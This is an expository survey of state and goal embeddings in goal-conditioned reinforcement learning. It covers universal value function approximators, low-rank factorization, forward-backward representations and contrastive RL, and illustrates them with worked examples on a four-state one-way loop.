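# State and goal embeddings in universal value functions and contrastive reinforcement learning

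## Values that depend on a goal

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many different goals, with a user or a program choosing the goal at the start of each attempt. Some of these agents turn the current state and the goal into two separate vectors (embeddings), then estimate how easily the agent can reach the goal from that state with a simple calculation on the vectors, such as an inner product or a distance. The geometry of the embeddings therefore encodes what the agent has learned about reachability. Universal value functions and contrastive reinforcement learning are two ways to train such agents, and both build on older ideas about how to score a situation.

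### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats acting as a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some state s. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of a box on the table. The agent chooses an action a according to a rule called the policy, π. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives after t steps is worth γ^t now. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) also interpret the discount as a probability. If the attempt breaks off with probability 1 − γ at every step, γ^t is the chance that it lasts long enough for the reward to arrive.

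The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from s onward under a particular policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Q is more useful than V for choosing actions, because an agent that knows Q can compare the available actions and take the best one. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy.

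An ordinary value function is specific to one task, so a new task requires learning a new function. A goal-conditioned value function also takes the goal as input. V(s, g) estimates how well an agent in state s will do at reaching goal g, and Q(s, a, g) estimates the same for an agent that takes action a next. The goal is usually a state, but it can also be a property that many states share, such as a box being at a certain spot regardless of where the robot arm is.

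The usual reference for the origin of this idea is Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. (There are older candidates. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) credits Schmidhuber and Huber, who in 1990 and 1991 gave a network extra inputs that encoded which task to carry out.) Kaelbling's algorithm, DG learning, does away with reward and counts steps. As Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets it out, DG*(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from s to g for an agent that starts with action a and then acts as well as possible. It is 0 if s is already the goal, and otherwise

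$$DG^*(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} DG^*(s',a',g),$$

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The agent picks the action with the lowest count. What an action does to the world has nothing to do with where the agent meant to go, so a single observed step can update the estimates for every goal at once. With this "all-goals updating", DG learning mastered changing goals on about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. The drawback is size. The table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which for a thousand states and four actions is already four million entries.

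In 2011, Sutton and colleagues instead gave each goal its own learner. Their system, Horde, consists of many "demons", each with its own value function, policy, reward and stopping rule, and all of them learn from the same stream of experience. In one experiment, a wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight ended up close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned took about 25,000 steps, so learning the eight skills in parallel took about half as many steps as learning them one at a time would have. The researchers expected that thousands more demons could have learned from the same run.

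Horde's demons shared their experience, but each learned its value function separately. Two goals one step apart have nearly the same value from almost every other state, yet a demon for one goal could not use what a demon for the other had learned. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) raised this objection to Horde in *Universal Value Function Approximators* and replaced the collection of demons with one network that estimates V(s, g) for any goal g in a set, including goals absent from its training.

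### Temporal distance on a one-way loop

Kaelbling's step count is an early example of a temporal distance, a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. This time depends on the policy being followed. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) distinguishes the time under the agent's current policy from the time under the best policy, and training methods differ in which of the two they estimate. Below, d(s, g) means the time under the best policy.

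In a simple example, four states, A, B, C and D, form a one-way loop. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next one, and D leads back to A. Each move gives a reward of −1. Going from A to B gives a total reward of −1, while going from B to A gives −3 because the agent has to pass through C and D.

| Distance d(s, g) | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
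| from B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| from C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| from D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A distance like this one, which obeys the triangle inequality but can differ between the way there and the way back, is a quasimetric.

To turn distances into values, pay the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and end the attempt there. If the agent arrives after T steps, the reward is worth γ^T, and V(s, g) is the expected value of that quantity, which is how Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, define it. On the loop nothing is random. The best policy arrives after exactly d(s, g) steps, so V*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g). For a discount of 0.5, every entry is 0.5^d:

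| Value V*(s, g) | goal A | goal B | goal C | goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| from B | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| from C | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| from D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |

The two tables hold the same information. Taking the logarithm of a value to base γ gives back the distance, and Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, simply define temporal distance as log_γ V*(s, g). (When outcomes are random this no longer equals the expected number of steps, since the average of γ^T differs from γ raised to the average T.)

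An agent can also use the table to choose its actions. If an agent is at A and its goal is C, moving on uses one step and leaves it at B, so Q(A, move, C) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Staying uses one step and leaves it at A, so Q(A, stay, C) = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Moving on has the higher value, so the agent correctly chooses it.

Many implementations instead give a reward of −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 from then on. The value is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the distance with the formula d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V). On the loop, distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become values of 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75. The order of the goals stays the same, so the choice of reward doesn't change the best policy. It can affect training, though, and Park and colleagues found that the −1 version worked better in practice.

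### The chance of being at the goal later

Value can also be a probability, and contrastive training depends on this reading. Pick a random moment in the agent's future, with nearer moments more likely: t = 0 with probability 1 − γ, t = 1 with probability (1 − γ)γ, t = 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on. The discounted occupancy of a state g is the probability that the agent is in g at that moment. For an agent that starts in s with action a and then follows policy π,

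$$p^{\pi}(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = g \mid s,a).$$

Now suppose the agent earns 1 on every step that it spends at the goal, with no end to the attempt. Its expected reward at step t is simply the probability of being at g at step t. The discounted sum of those rewards is therefore

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a,g) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = g \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;p^{\pi}(g \mid s,a).$$

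So Q is proportional to the probability of being at the goal later. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the two equal in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by scaling the reward by 1 − γ. In continuous spaces, where the probability of hitting any exact state is zero, the same result holds for probability densities. Any technique for estimating probabilities can therefore be used to estimate Q. Contrastive training is one such technique, which trains a network to distinguish states that later followed a state-action pair from states drawn at random.

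On the loop, an agent that starts at A, goes to B and stays there is at A when t = 0 and at B from then on. With γ = 0.5, the random moment falls at t = 0 half the time, so the occupancy of B is 0.5, the same as the entry in the value table. The two match here for every starting point and goal, because an agent that takes the shortest route to g and stays there has an occupancy of γ^d at g. An agent that keeps circling is at B only at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, so its occupancy of B is about 0.27. Occupancy always depends on the policy, so a method that estimates it from recorded behaviour gets the occupancy of the policy that produced the recordings.

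### Hindsight relabelling

An agent rewarded only at the goal hardly ever earns a reward early in training. The standard remedy is hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent did reach as if it had been the goal. This is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot still shows how to score if the net were further right. They tested the method on a task where each action flips one bit of a string and the agent has to match a target string. A standard deep Q-learning agent could handle strings of up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling could handle up to 50. According to Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All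 at Once*, this has become the ubiquitous way to relabel when the reward is binary. Kaelbling's all-goals updating also relied on the goal having no effect on how the world responds, but it updated every goal, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues pick a few informative ones. The sampler that Chowdhury and colleagues describe as standard for learning from recorded data uses the current state, a later state on the same trajectory, or a random state from the whole dataset as the goal. The delay to the later state follows the same geometric distribution as the random moment in the definition of occupancy.

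### One input or two encoders

A table will do for four states. Camera images or joint angles call for a neural network, and Schaul and colleagues describe two ways to build it. In the concatenated design, the state and the goal go in side by side as one long vector, and the network computes the value from the whole. In the two-stream design, one encoder φ turns the state into an embedding, another encoder ψ turns the goal into an embedding of the same length, and a simple function h combines them:

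$$V(s,g) = h(\varphi(s), \psi(g)).$$

Here h can be an inner product or a distance. A value estimate of this form is called a factorized critic. If it also scores actions, the first encoder takes the pair (s, a).

In the loop, a concatenated network can compute the sixteen values in any way its layers allow, whereas a factorized critic must compute them from inner products of four state vectors and four goal vectors. Park and colleagues note that inner products can in principle approximate any function of two inputs arbitrarily closely on a bounded domain, so the restriction matters mainly when the vectors have few dimensions.

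The restriction makes training faster. Eysenbach and colleagues train on batches of 256 examples. Encoding the 256 state-action pairs and 256 goals once each is enough to score all 65,536 combinations, whereas a concatenated network would need a separate pass for each one. The restriction may also help the network learn. *SUN* (2026) notes that when state and goal are concatenated, the network must learn from scratch how they interact, and that separate streams merging late are standard in goal-conditioned value functions.

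Combining the state and goal embeddings only at the end has a drawback, because the state encoder has to work without knowing the goal. Matthews and colleagues saw a similar problem with a network that takes only the state as input and outputs values for every goal at once. On a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, it did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than an ordinary goal-conditioned network on easy ones. They suspect that the network spread its capacity over hundreds of goals that no one had requested. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) describes one intermediate design, which keeps the inner product but gives the state to both encoders, so the second vector depends on the state as well as the goal.

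### Critic and actor

With two actions, as on the loop, an agent can score both and take the better one. A robot arm has a continuous range of motions, so it cannot score every one. The common solution is to train a second network, called the actor or policy network, alongside the critic. The critic estimates Q(s, a, g), which measures how well action a serves goal g in state s. The actor outputs an action, and training adjusts its weights to raise the critic's scores for its actions. When the agent learns from a fixed dataset, the actor's training objective usually includes a term that keeps it close to the recorded behaviour, because the critic's scores for unfamiliar actions are unreliable.

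The actor and critic receive the goal separately. In the contrastive agents of Eysenbach and colleagues, the critic encodes the goal on its own and combines it with the state only in the final inner product. The actor has its own weights and takes the observation and goal joined as one input, without using the critic's goal embedding. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, call the place where state and goal are combined the "goal interface". They report that every goal-representation method they know of joins the two into one input for an ordinary network. In some of those methods, the input includes a learned goal embedding. Park and colleagues, for instance, first train a factorized value function and then give its goal embedding to the policy in place of the raw goal.

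More commonly, the critic's geometry shapes the actor only during training, so deleting the critic from a trained agent doesn't change its behaviour unless a planning procedure still uses the distances. This leaves two separate questions about the geometry. How does it help an agent reach goals it never practised? And is it an internal goal, something in the agent that represents what the agent is trying to bring about, or is it closer to a map of which states can be reached from which others?

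## Factoring a table of values into state codes and goal codes

The value table for the one-way loop has sixteen entries, one for each combination of state and goal. In a larger world, most entries are nearly redundant, because neighbouring states have similar values and so do neighbouring goals. Schaul and colleagues used this redundancy to compress the table into one short vector (a code, or embedding) per state and one per goal. The compressed table is useful mainly because it also gives estimates for combinations that never came up in training.

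### Rows, columns and rank

Take a table with one row per state and one column per goal. A factorization of size n gives each state s a vector φ_s of n numbers and each goal g a vector ψ_g of n numbers, such that

$$V(s,g)\;\approx\;\varphi_s^\top\psi_g\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varphi_{s,k}\,\psi_{g,k}.$$

The rank of the table is the smallest vector length n at which dot products of state and goal vectors can reproduce the table exactly. A table for 1,000 states and 1,000 goals has a million entries, but giving each state and each goal a vector of length 10 takes only 20,000 numbers. If the table has low rank, or is close to one that does, there are far fewer numbers to learn.

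An exact factorization always exists if the vectors can have as many entries as there are states. Let φ_s be 1 in a position reserved for s and 0 elsewhere, and let ψ_g be the whole column for g. This saves no space, but it shows that a goal embedding compresses the list of how well the agent would do at reaching g from every state. Park and colleagues call the corresponding list of temporal distances the dual representation of the goal. They prove that an agent can still act optimally if it receives this list instead of the goal.

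The singular value decomposition is the standard way to find good short vectors. It writes the table as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, scaled by a "singular value" that measures the layer's size. Keeping the n largest layers gives the closest table of rank n in squared error.

The resulting vectors aren't unique. Doubling every state vector and halving every goal vector leaves every dot product unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, replacing φ with Aᵀφ and ψ with A⁻¹ψ gives the same table. The values therefore don't determine what a single coordinate means, or even how far apart two goal vectors are.

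### The two-stage method

A factorization only covers the states and goals in the table. A new goal has no column and so no vector, however similar it is to the old ones. Schaul and colleagues solved this with a two-stage procedure:

1. Lay out the values for the observed states and the training goals as a table and factor it. Each row now has a target vector, and so does each column.
2. Train one network φ to predict a row's target vector from a description of the state, such as its pixels. Train another network ψ to predict a column's target vector from a description of the goal.

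To estimate V(s, g) for any pair, run both networks and take the inner product. An optional third stage fine-tunes the two networks together.

The first stage also works on a table with gaps. The technique for this is matrix completion, which fits the vectors to the known entries and fills in the rest with their products. In a tiny example, suppose that state 1 has values of 0.8 and 0.4 for two goals, and that state 2 has a value of 0.4 for the first goal and no recorded value for the second. If the table has rank one, its rows are proportional, so the missing value must be 0.2. The agent gets a value for a state and a goal that it never saw together. But the 0.2 comes entirely from the rank-one assumption, and if the assumption is wrong the true value could be anything. (*Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later brought matrix completion into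 deep reinforcement learning more generally, and reported benefits on tasks whose value functions have this kind of structure.)

### Experiments with correct values

In their first experiments, Schaul and colleagues trained on true values to test the factorization separately from the difficulty of learning values by trial and error. They measured the squared error of the estimates and the "policy quality", which is the reward of an agent that acts on the estimates, scaled so that 1 is optimal and 0 is no better than random behaviour.

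In a grid world with four rooms, three dimensions captured much of the table's structure. The first seemed to separate room interiors from corners, and the other two together seemed to encode which room a cell was in. As the researchers added dimensions, the policy became optimal early, while the error in the values kept falling. An agent only needs to rank its available moves correctly, so it can tolerate considerable error in the values. When the researchers hid a growing share of the entries and completed the table with seven-dimensional vectors, policy quality declined gradually.

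The other test world, Lava World, has deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. On a version with two 7×7 rooms, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the same two-stream network end to end. The factorization took negligible computation. The concatenated design can't use two-stage training because it has no separate state and goal vectors to serve as targets.

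The next experiments tested new goals. When a random half of the goals in a one-room Lava World were held out, seven-dimensional embeddings still gave useful values for them. In a three-room version, a network already trained on other goals did well on the test goals after about 1,000 further samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch. These held-out goals lay among the training goals. A harder test used the four-room world, with training only on goals in three of the rooms. Policy quality for goals in the fourth room was 24% ± 8%, clearly better than random but far from optimal. This result depended on having states from the fourth room in the training data and on sharing features between the two encoders, so that what the state encoder had learned about the room could carry over to the goal encoder.

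*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) reports a better result on a similar test. Its agent chooses among multi-step skills as well as single actions, so the table gains an axis for skills and another for actions, and each axis has its own network. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached goals in the fourth room in the fewest possible steps. However, the test covered only three goals, and Arora used 50 dimensions to reproduce the original table accurately, compared with three or seven in the earlier work.

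### Experiments with learned values

A real agent has to estimate the values before factoring them. Schaul and colleagues first took the estimates from Horde, an earlier system in which each "demon" learns about one goal. The table had one column for each demon and one row for each moment in the recorded experience. With 12 demons in a three-room Lava World, the squared error was 0.6 on the demons' own goals and 0.4 on 25 new ones.

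They then scaled up to the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet. They trained 150 demons on screen images and built a universal value function from 29 of them. For five pellets whose demons were not among the 29, its value maps resembled those the demons had learned directly. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the comparison is visual and the researchers describe the resulting policies only as "decent", based on preliminary experiments for which they give no numbers.

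Their last version dropped the demons and the table. It trained the two-stream network by bootstrapping, which moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This was prone to instability, because an error for one goal can spread to others through the shared weights and then feed into the next round of targets. The researchers could stabilise it with much smaller learning rates, or by replacing the inner product with

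$$h(\varphi(s,a),\psi(g)) = \gamma^{\lVert \varphi(s,a)-\psi(g)\rVert},$$

where the exponent is the straight-line distance between the embeddings. The output now always lies between 0 and 1, as the true values do. The formula also has the same shape as V* = γ^d, with a distance between vectors in place of the temporal distance. In a Lava World with two 10×10 rooms, this agent never reached full policy quality, but it generalised well as long as training covered about a quarter of the state-goal pairs.

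### How well the one-way loop compresses

The value table of the one-way loop, with a discount of 0.5, has singular values of 1.875, 0.839, 0.839 and 0.625. None is zero, so an exact factorization needs four dimensions, as many as there are states. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared table entries, 5.3125. The first layer accounts for 1.875² ≈ 3.52 of that, or about 66%.

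The loop looks the same from every state, so the entries of the compressed table still depend only on the number of steps to the goal when one or three dimensions remain:

| Steps to the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| One dimension | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Three dimensions | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.094 | 0.281 |

One dimension gives the same value everywhere, so the agent can't use it to choose actions. Three dimensions capture about 93% of the squared values, but the agent still fails. Three steps from the goal, its current state has a value of 0.281 and the next state has a value of 0.094, so it stays there forever.

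Suppose the agent can go round the loop in both directions. The true values are then 1 at the goal, 0.5 one step away and 0.25 two steps away. This table also has rank four, and a three-dimensional approximation gives 0.94, 0.56 and 0.19. These values are all wrong, but their order is right, so the agent still acts perfectly. Similarly, policy quality in the four rooms levelled off before the error did. A low-rank approximation can therefore be good enough to act on before it is accurate, but this isn't guaranteed, and it doesn't happen on the one-way loop.

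How much of the squared values a factorization captures is a poor guide to which case applies. With a discount of 0.99 on the one-way loop, all the values lie between 0.97 and 1, and a single dimension captures 99.99% of the sum of their squares. But that dimension gives every state-goal pair the same value, so everything the agent needs is in the remaining 0.01%.

### When low rank is a reasonable assumption

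Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, worked out when short vectors should suffice for a closely related table, the successor measure M^π(s, s′) of a fixed policy π. This is the discounted occupancy of s′ for an agent that starts in s, without the factor 1 − γ. It is called a "successor state matrix" when there are finitely many states. If P is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, then M = (I − γP)⁻¹. In the one-way loop, the value table is 1 − γ⁴ times the M of an agent that keeps circling, so the two tables have the same rank.

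Blier and colleagues factor M as F(s)ᵀB(s′), where F is a "forward" embedding of where a state leads and B is a "backward" embedding of how an agent gets to a state. They note that the factorization is exact only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are states, but the approximation can still be good if the singular values fall off quickly. For an agent that wanders at random around a ring of N states, with γ close to 1, the singular values after the first are roughly N²/(2π²k²) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a few dimensions approximate M well. The researchers argue that the same kind of decline is typical of random diffusion in continuous spaces.

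If the agent only moves forward around the ring, the table's singular values are 1/|1 − γe^(2πik/N)|, or roughly N/(2πk) for small k. They shrink only as 1/k, so reaching a given accuracy takes more dimensions.

Compression removes fine detail first. According to Blier and colleagues, a low-rank M keeps long-range structure and smooths over rapid changes from one state to the next, such as a checkerboard of rewards. On the four-state loop, the layer that three dimensions leave out is such a checkerboard, alternately adding and subtracting 0.156. The agent lost information about which of two adjacent states was better, which matters a great deal when the goal is a single exact state.

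### Vectors that describe a reward

Several other schemes compute values from products of two vectors. They differ in what the second vector represents and which policy the values describe.

| Scheme | Formula | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stream universal value function | V(s, g) ≈ φ(s)ᵀψ(g) | a goal |
| Successor features | Q^π(s, a) = m^π(s, a)ᵀw | a reward, under one fixed policy π |
| Universal successor features | Q(s, a, w, z) = m(s, a, z)ᵀw | a reward, while z selects the policy |
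| Forward-backward representation | Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz | a goal or any other reward, which also selects the policy |
| Bilinear value network | Q(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s, g) | a goal relative to the current state |

Successor features are built from features of each step that might matter, such as whether the agent picks up an object or goes through a door. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa et al., 2018) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = xᵀw, where x is the vector of features and w is the vector of weights. Let m^π(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The expected discounted reward is then m^π(s, a)ᵀw. If the reward changes, only w changes, so the agent can immediately compute how well its old policy would do under the new reward.

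Evaluating an old policy doesn't by itself give a good policy for the new task, so the usual next step is to evaluate every stored policy under the new w and take the action with the highest score among them. Universal successor features also make the policy an input. The vector z represents the policy that would be best for reward z, so setting z = w gives the value of a policy made for the new task, as in a universal value function.

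A table of optimal values by goal doesn't fit the basic form with one fixed policy, because the values in each column are for a policy that heads for that column's goal. Park and colleagues note that their own embeddings approximate optimal values and so aren't the successor features of any fixed policy. Successor features are also hard to use for reaching arbitrary states if the designer picks the features in advance, because every possible goal state needs its own feature, and a continuous space has infinitely many states.

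### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, got around this obstacle by learning the features as well. They factor the successor measure for a whole family of policies at once. Each policy π_z has a vector z as its label, and

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\;\approx\;F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ appears in the training data. (The original version applies B to state-action pairs, but many later ones use states alone.) Training needs no rewards. The route from this factorization to an optimal policy is short:

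1. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is the sum over future states of M(s, a, s′) times the reward r(s′).
2. Substituting the factorization gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r is the average of B(s′)r(s′) over the training data.
3. By definition, policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.
4. Now choose z = z_r. The policy then always takes the action that its own Q-function ranks highest, and a policy with this property is optimal.

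If the only reward is at a goal g, then z_r is B(g), up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the choice of action. The goal's embedding therefore appears twice in the formula, as an input to F that selects a policy and as the vector that turns F's output into a value.

This lets the agent combine goals in ways that goal-conditioned values don't allow. To reach g₀ while avoiding g₁, the agent can use B(g₀) − λB(g₁), where λ sets the penalty. With B(g₀) + B(g₁), it heads for the nearer of the two goals. In a two-stream universal value function, adding two goal vectors only adds the two values, which doesn't give the value of reaching the nearer goal.

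In Ms. Pacman, with 148 screen positions as goals, a goal-conditioned deep Q-learning agent failed completely without hindsight relabelling. The forward-backward agent matched the version with relabelling and learned faster. In a four-room maze, however, an agent with 25-dimensional vectors often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it. With 75 dimensions, the value map was much sharper. Schaul and colleagues needed only about seven dimensions for 90% policy quality, but their vectors only had to fit the optimal values for single goals, whereas F and B have to fit the future visits of a whole family of policies.

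In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed that exact forward and backward vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the successor measure always has full rank. In continuous spaces that number is infinite. With shorter vectors, the error in the optimal values is arbitrarily large for some reward function. This result concerns the worst reward, and reaching a typical goal may be much easier.

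Zheng and colleagues also found that the training is circular, because F and B depend on the policies and the policies depend on F. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once. Across ten simulated control domains, it did 24% better on average than the original FB without further training for the task. This suggests that unstable training, rather than low rank, caused some of the original's weakness.

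### Letting the state into both factors

The plain product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) uses the same goal vector in every state. *Bilinear value networks* argues that this is too restrictive for complex environments. In a room with a wall, the way to a goal may be left from one spot and right from another. Since ψ(g) is the same in both spots, φ(s, a) has to account for the whole difference. The paper proposes φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s, g) instead, where φ captures what an action does and ψ captures where to go from s to reach g.

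Tests of this on simulated robot tasks used 16-dimensional vectors and networks of matched size. On eight tasks with a dexterous robot hand, the agent learned faster than the alternatives on six and equally fast on two. A version with only three dimensions still beat the concatenated network on the task used for that comparison. The choice of inputs to φ and ψ mattered, and φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), φ(s, a, g)ᵀψ(g) and φ(s, a)ᵀψ(a, g) all did worse. Replacing the inner product with a straight-line distance made no difference to final performance.

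This formula makes a much weaker low-rank assumption: the table of actions by goals must have low rank for each state separately, rather than the table of all states and goals. The loop has two actions, so two dimensions are always enough for exact values, compared with four for the plain product. This holds trivially, because ψ(s, g) could contain the Q-values of the two actions. The second encoder would then be an ordinary network that takes the concatenated state and goal and outputs both Q-values, and the first encoder would only select the one for the given action.

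The researchers tested how cleanly the two roles separate by training agents on some goals, freezing φ, and continuing training on other goals. If φ(s, a) contains only the effects of actions, adapting to new goals should require changing only ψ(s, g). The frozen version beat the concatenated network but levelled off below the version in which both encoders could change, so the separation was only partial. Goal embeddings are also harder to interpret, since a goal has a different embedding for every state from which the agent pursues it, instead of a single one.

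### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent goal-conditioned agents have kept the plain inner product but generally train both encoders directly on recorded experience, without factoring a table first. Park and colleagues do this in their dual representations, and *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same design. It uses the fact that when an agent moves from s to s′, its value changes by exactly ψ(g)ᵀ(φ(s′) − φ(s)). The goal vector is thus a direction in the space of state embeddings, and a good action moves the state embedding along it. *DAGR* (2026) also starts with the plain product, at 256 dimensions, but then adjusts the goal vector to the current state before passing it to the policy, an approach similar to bilinear value networks.

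Forward-backward representations are most widely used in agents that receive their task only after training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the state-of-the-art methods are based on either these representations or universal successor features. As with φ and ψ, scaling F up and B down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged, so training usually includes an extra term that keeps the components of B uncorrelated and of equal size, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The two approaches are also closely related. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) treats F as the successor features of B, and trains it with several discount factors so that one controller can evaluate both short and long horizons.

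Humanoid robots are now a common application. *P-BFM* (2026) combines a forward-backward controller with perception of the terrain. *S-BFM* (2026) builds on an earlier controller, BFM-Zero, which had learned body postures without encoding where the robot was. *S-BFM* therefore adds the robot's position and heading to the input of B. Encoding a target state with B and rescaling the result gives the label of a policy that moves the robot towards that state. The inputs to B limit which goals are possible. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the B of one such controller receives information only about the robot's own joints and body parts, so a reward for moving a cube or opening a door isn't a function of anything B encodes.

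The plain inner product is also the standard critic in contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the two algorithms Sakib and colleagues use in their tests. In that algorithm, the inner product is a classifier's score rather than an estimate of the value.

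## The inner product as a log probability ratio

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains the two encoders, without rewards, as a classifier that separates later states of a trajectory from random ones. The classifier's score is the inner product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), and for an optimal classifier this score equals the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities. For a given goal, that ratio ranks actions in the same order as a Q-function, so the actor can use the classifier as its critic.

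### Training the critic and the actor

In the version of Eysenbach and colleagues, a round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of state-action pairs from the stored trajectories.
2. For each pair, draw a number of steps t from the geometric distribution in the definition of discounted occupancy, and look up the state t steps later in the same trajectory. This is the pair's positive goal.
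3. Use the positive goals of the other pairs in the batch as this pair's negative goals.
4. Compute the score f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) for every combination, then adjust both encoders to raise the scores of positives and lower the scores of negatives.
5. Adjust the actor so that its actions get higher scores.

For one positive goal g⁺ and one negative goal g⁻, step 4 maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^+)\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big),$$

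where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier. Step 2 is hindsight relabelling, which most agents add to an existing algorithm. Here it supplies the entire training signal for the critic.

The choice of goals the actor practises on in step 5 matters in practice, although in theory it shouldn't as long as every goal has some chance of coming up. Eysenbach and colleagues got their best results with random goals and consistently poor ones with later states from the same trajectory, perhaps because those goals are too easy. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, found the opposite on their tasks, so the best choice seems to depend on the setting.

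### Why the best score is a log ratio

Fix a state-action pair (s, a) and a goal g. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that g comes up as the positive goal, and p(g) the probability that it comes up as a negative one. On average, g contributes

$$p(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\,\log(1-\sigma(f))$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(g | s, a)(1 − σ(f)) = p(g)σ(f), and therefore

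$$\sigma(f^*)=\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g\mid s,a)+p(g)},\qquad f^*(s,a,g)=\log p(g\mid s,a)-\log p(g).$$

The first term is the logarithm of the discounted occupancy, which equals Q when the reward includes the factor 1 − γ. The critic is thus log Q minus a term that depends only on the goal. That term drops out when the actor compares two actions for the same goal:

$$f^*(s,a_1,g)-f^*(s,a_2,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a_1)}{p(g\mid s,a_2)}.$$

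This is a large practical advantage, because nobody has to estimate p(g), which would be very hard when goals are camera images. But p(g) doesn't cancel when we compare different goals. If an agent is equally likely to reach two goals, the one that is more common in the data gets the lower score, so turning scores into distances requires a further correction.

In practice, batches contain many more negatives than positives. With 255 negatives for each positive, every optimal score is lower by ln 255, or about 5.5, than with equal numbers, so comparisons between scores don't change. Eysenbach and colleagues tried giving positives and negatives equal total weight and saw no effect on performance.

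### Scores on the one-way loop

Suppose the agent on the four-state loop always moves on, the discount is 0.5 and the occupancy counts the present state. At the random future moment, the agent is k steps ahead of its present state with probability 0.5^(k+1)/(1 − 0.5⁴), for k = 0, 1, 2 or 3. The denominator accounts for later laps. All four states are equally common in the data, so p(g) = 0.25.

| Steps to the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
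|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy p(g \| s, a) | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Classifier's probability σ(f*) | 0.681 | 0.516 | 0.348 | 0.211 |
| Score f* | 0.758 | 0.065 | −0.629 | −1.322 |

Each extra step from the goal halves the occupancy, so the score falls by ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The scores are therefore evenly spaced, whereas values bunch together far from the goal.

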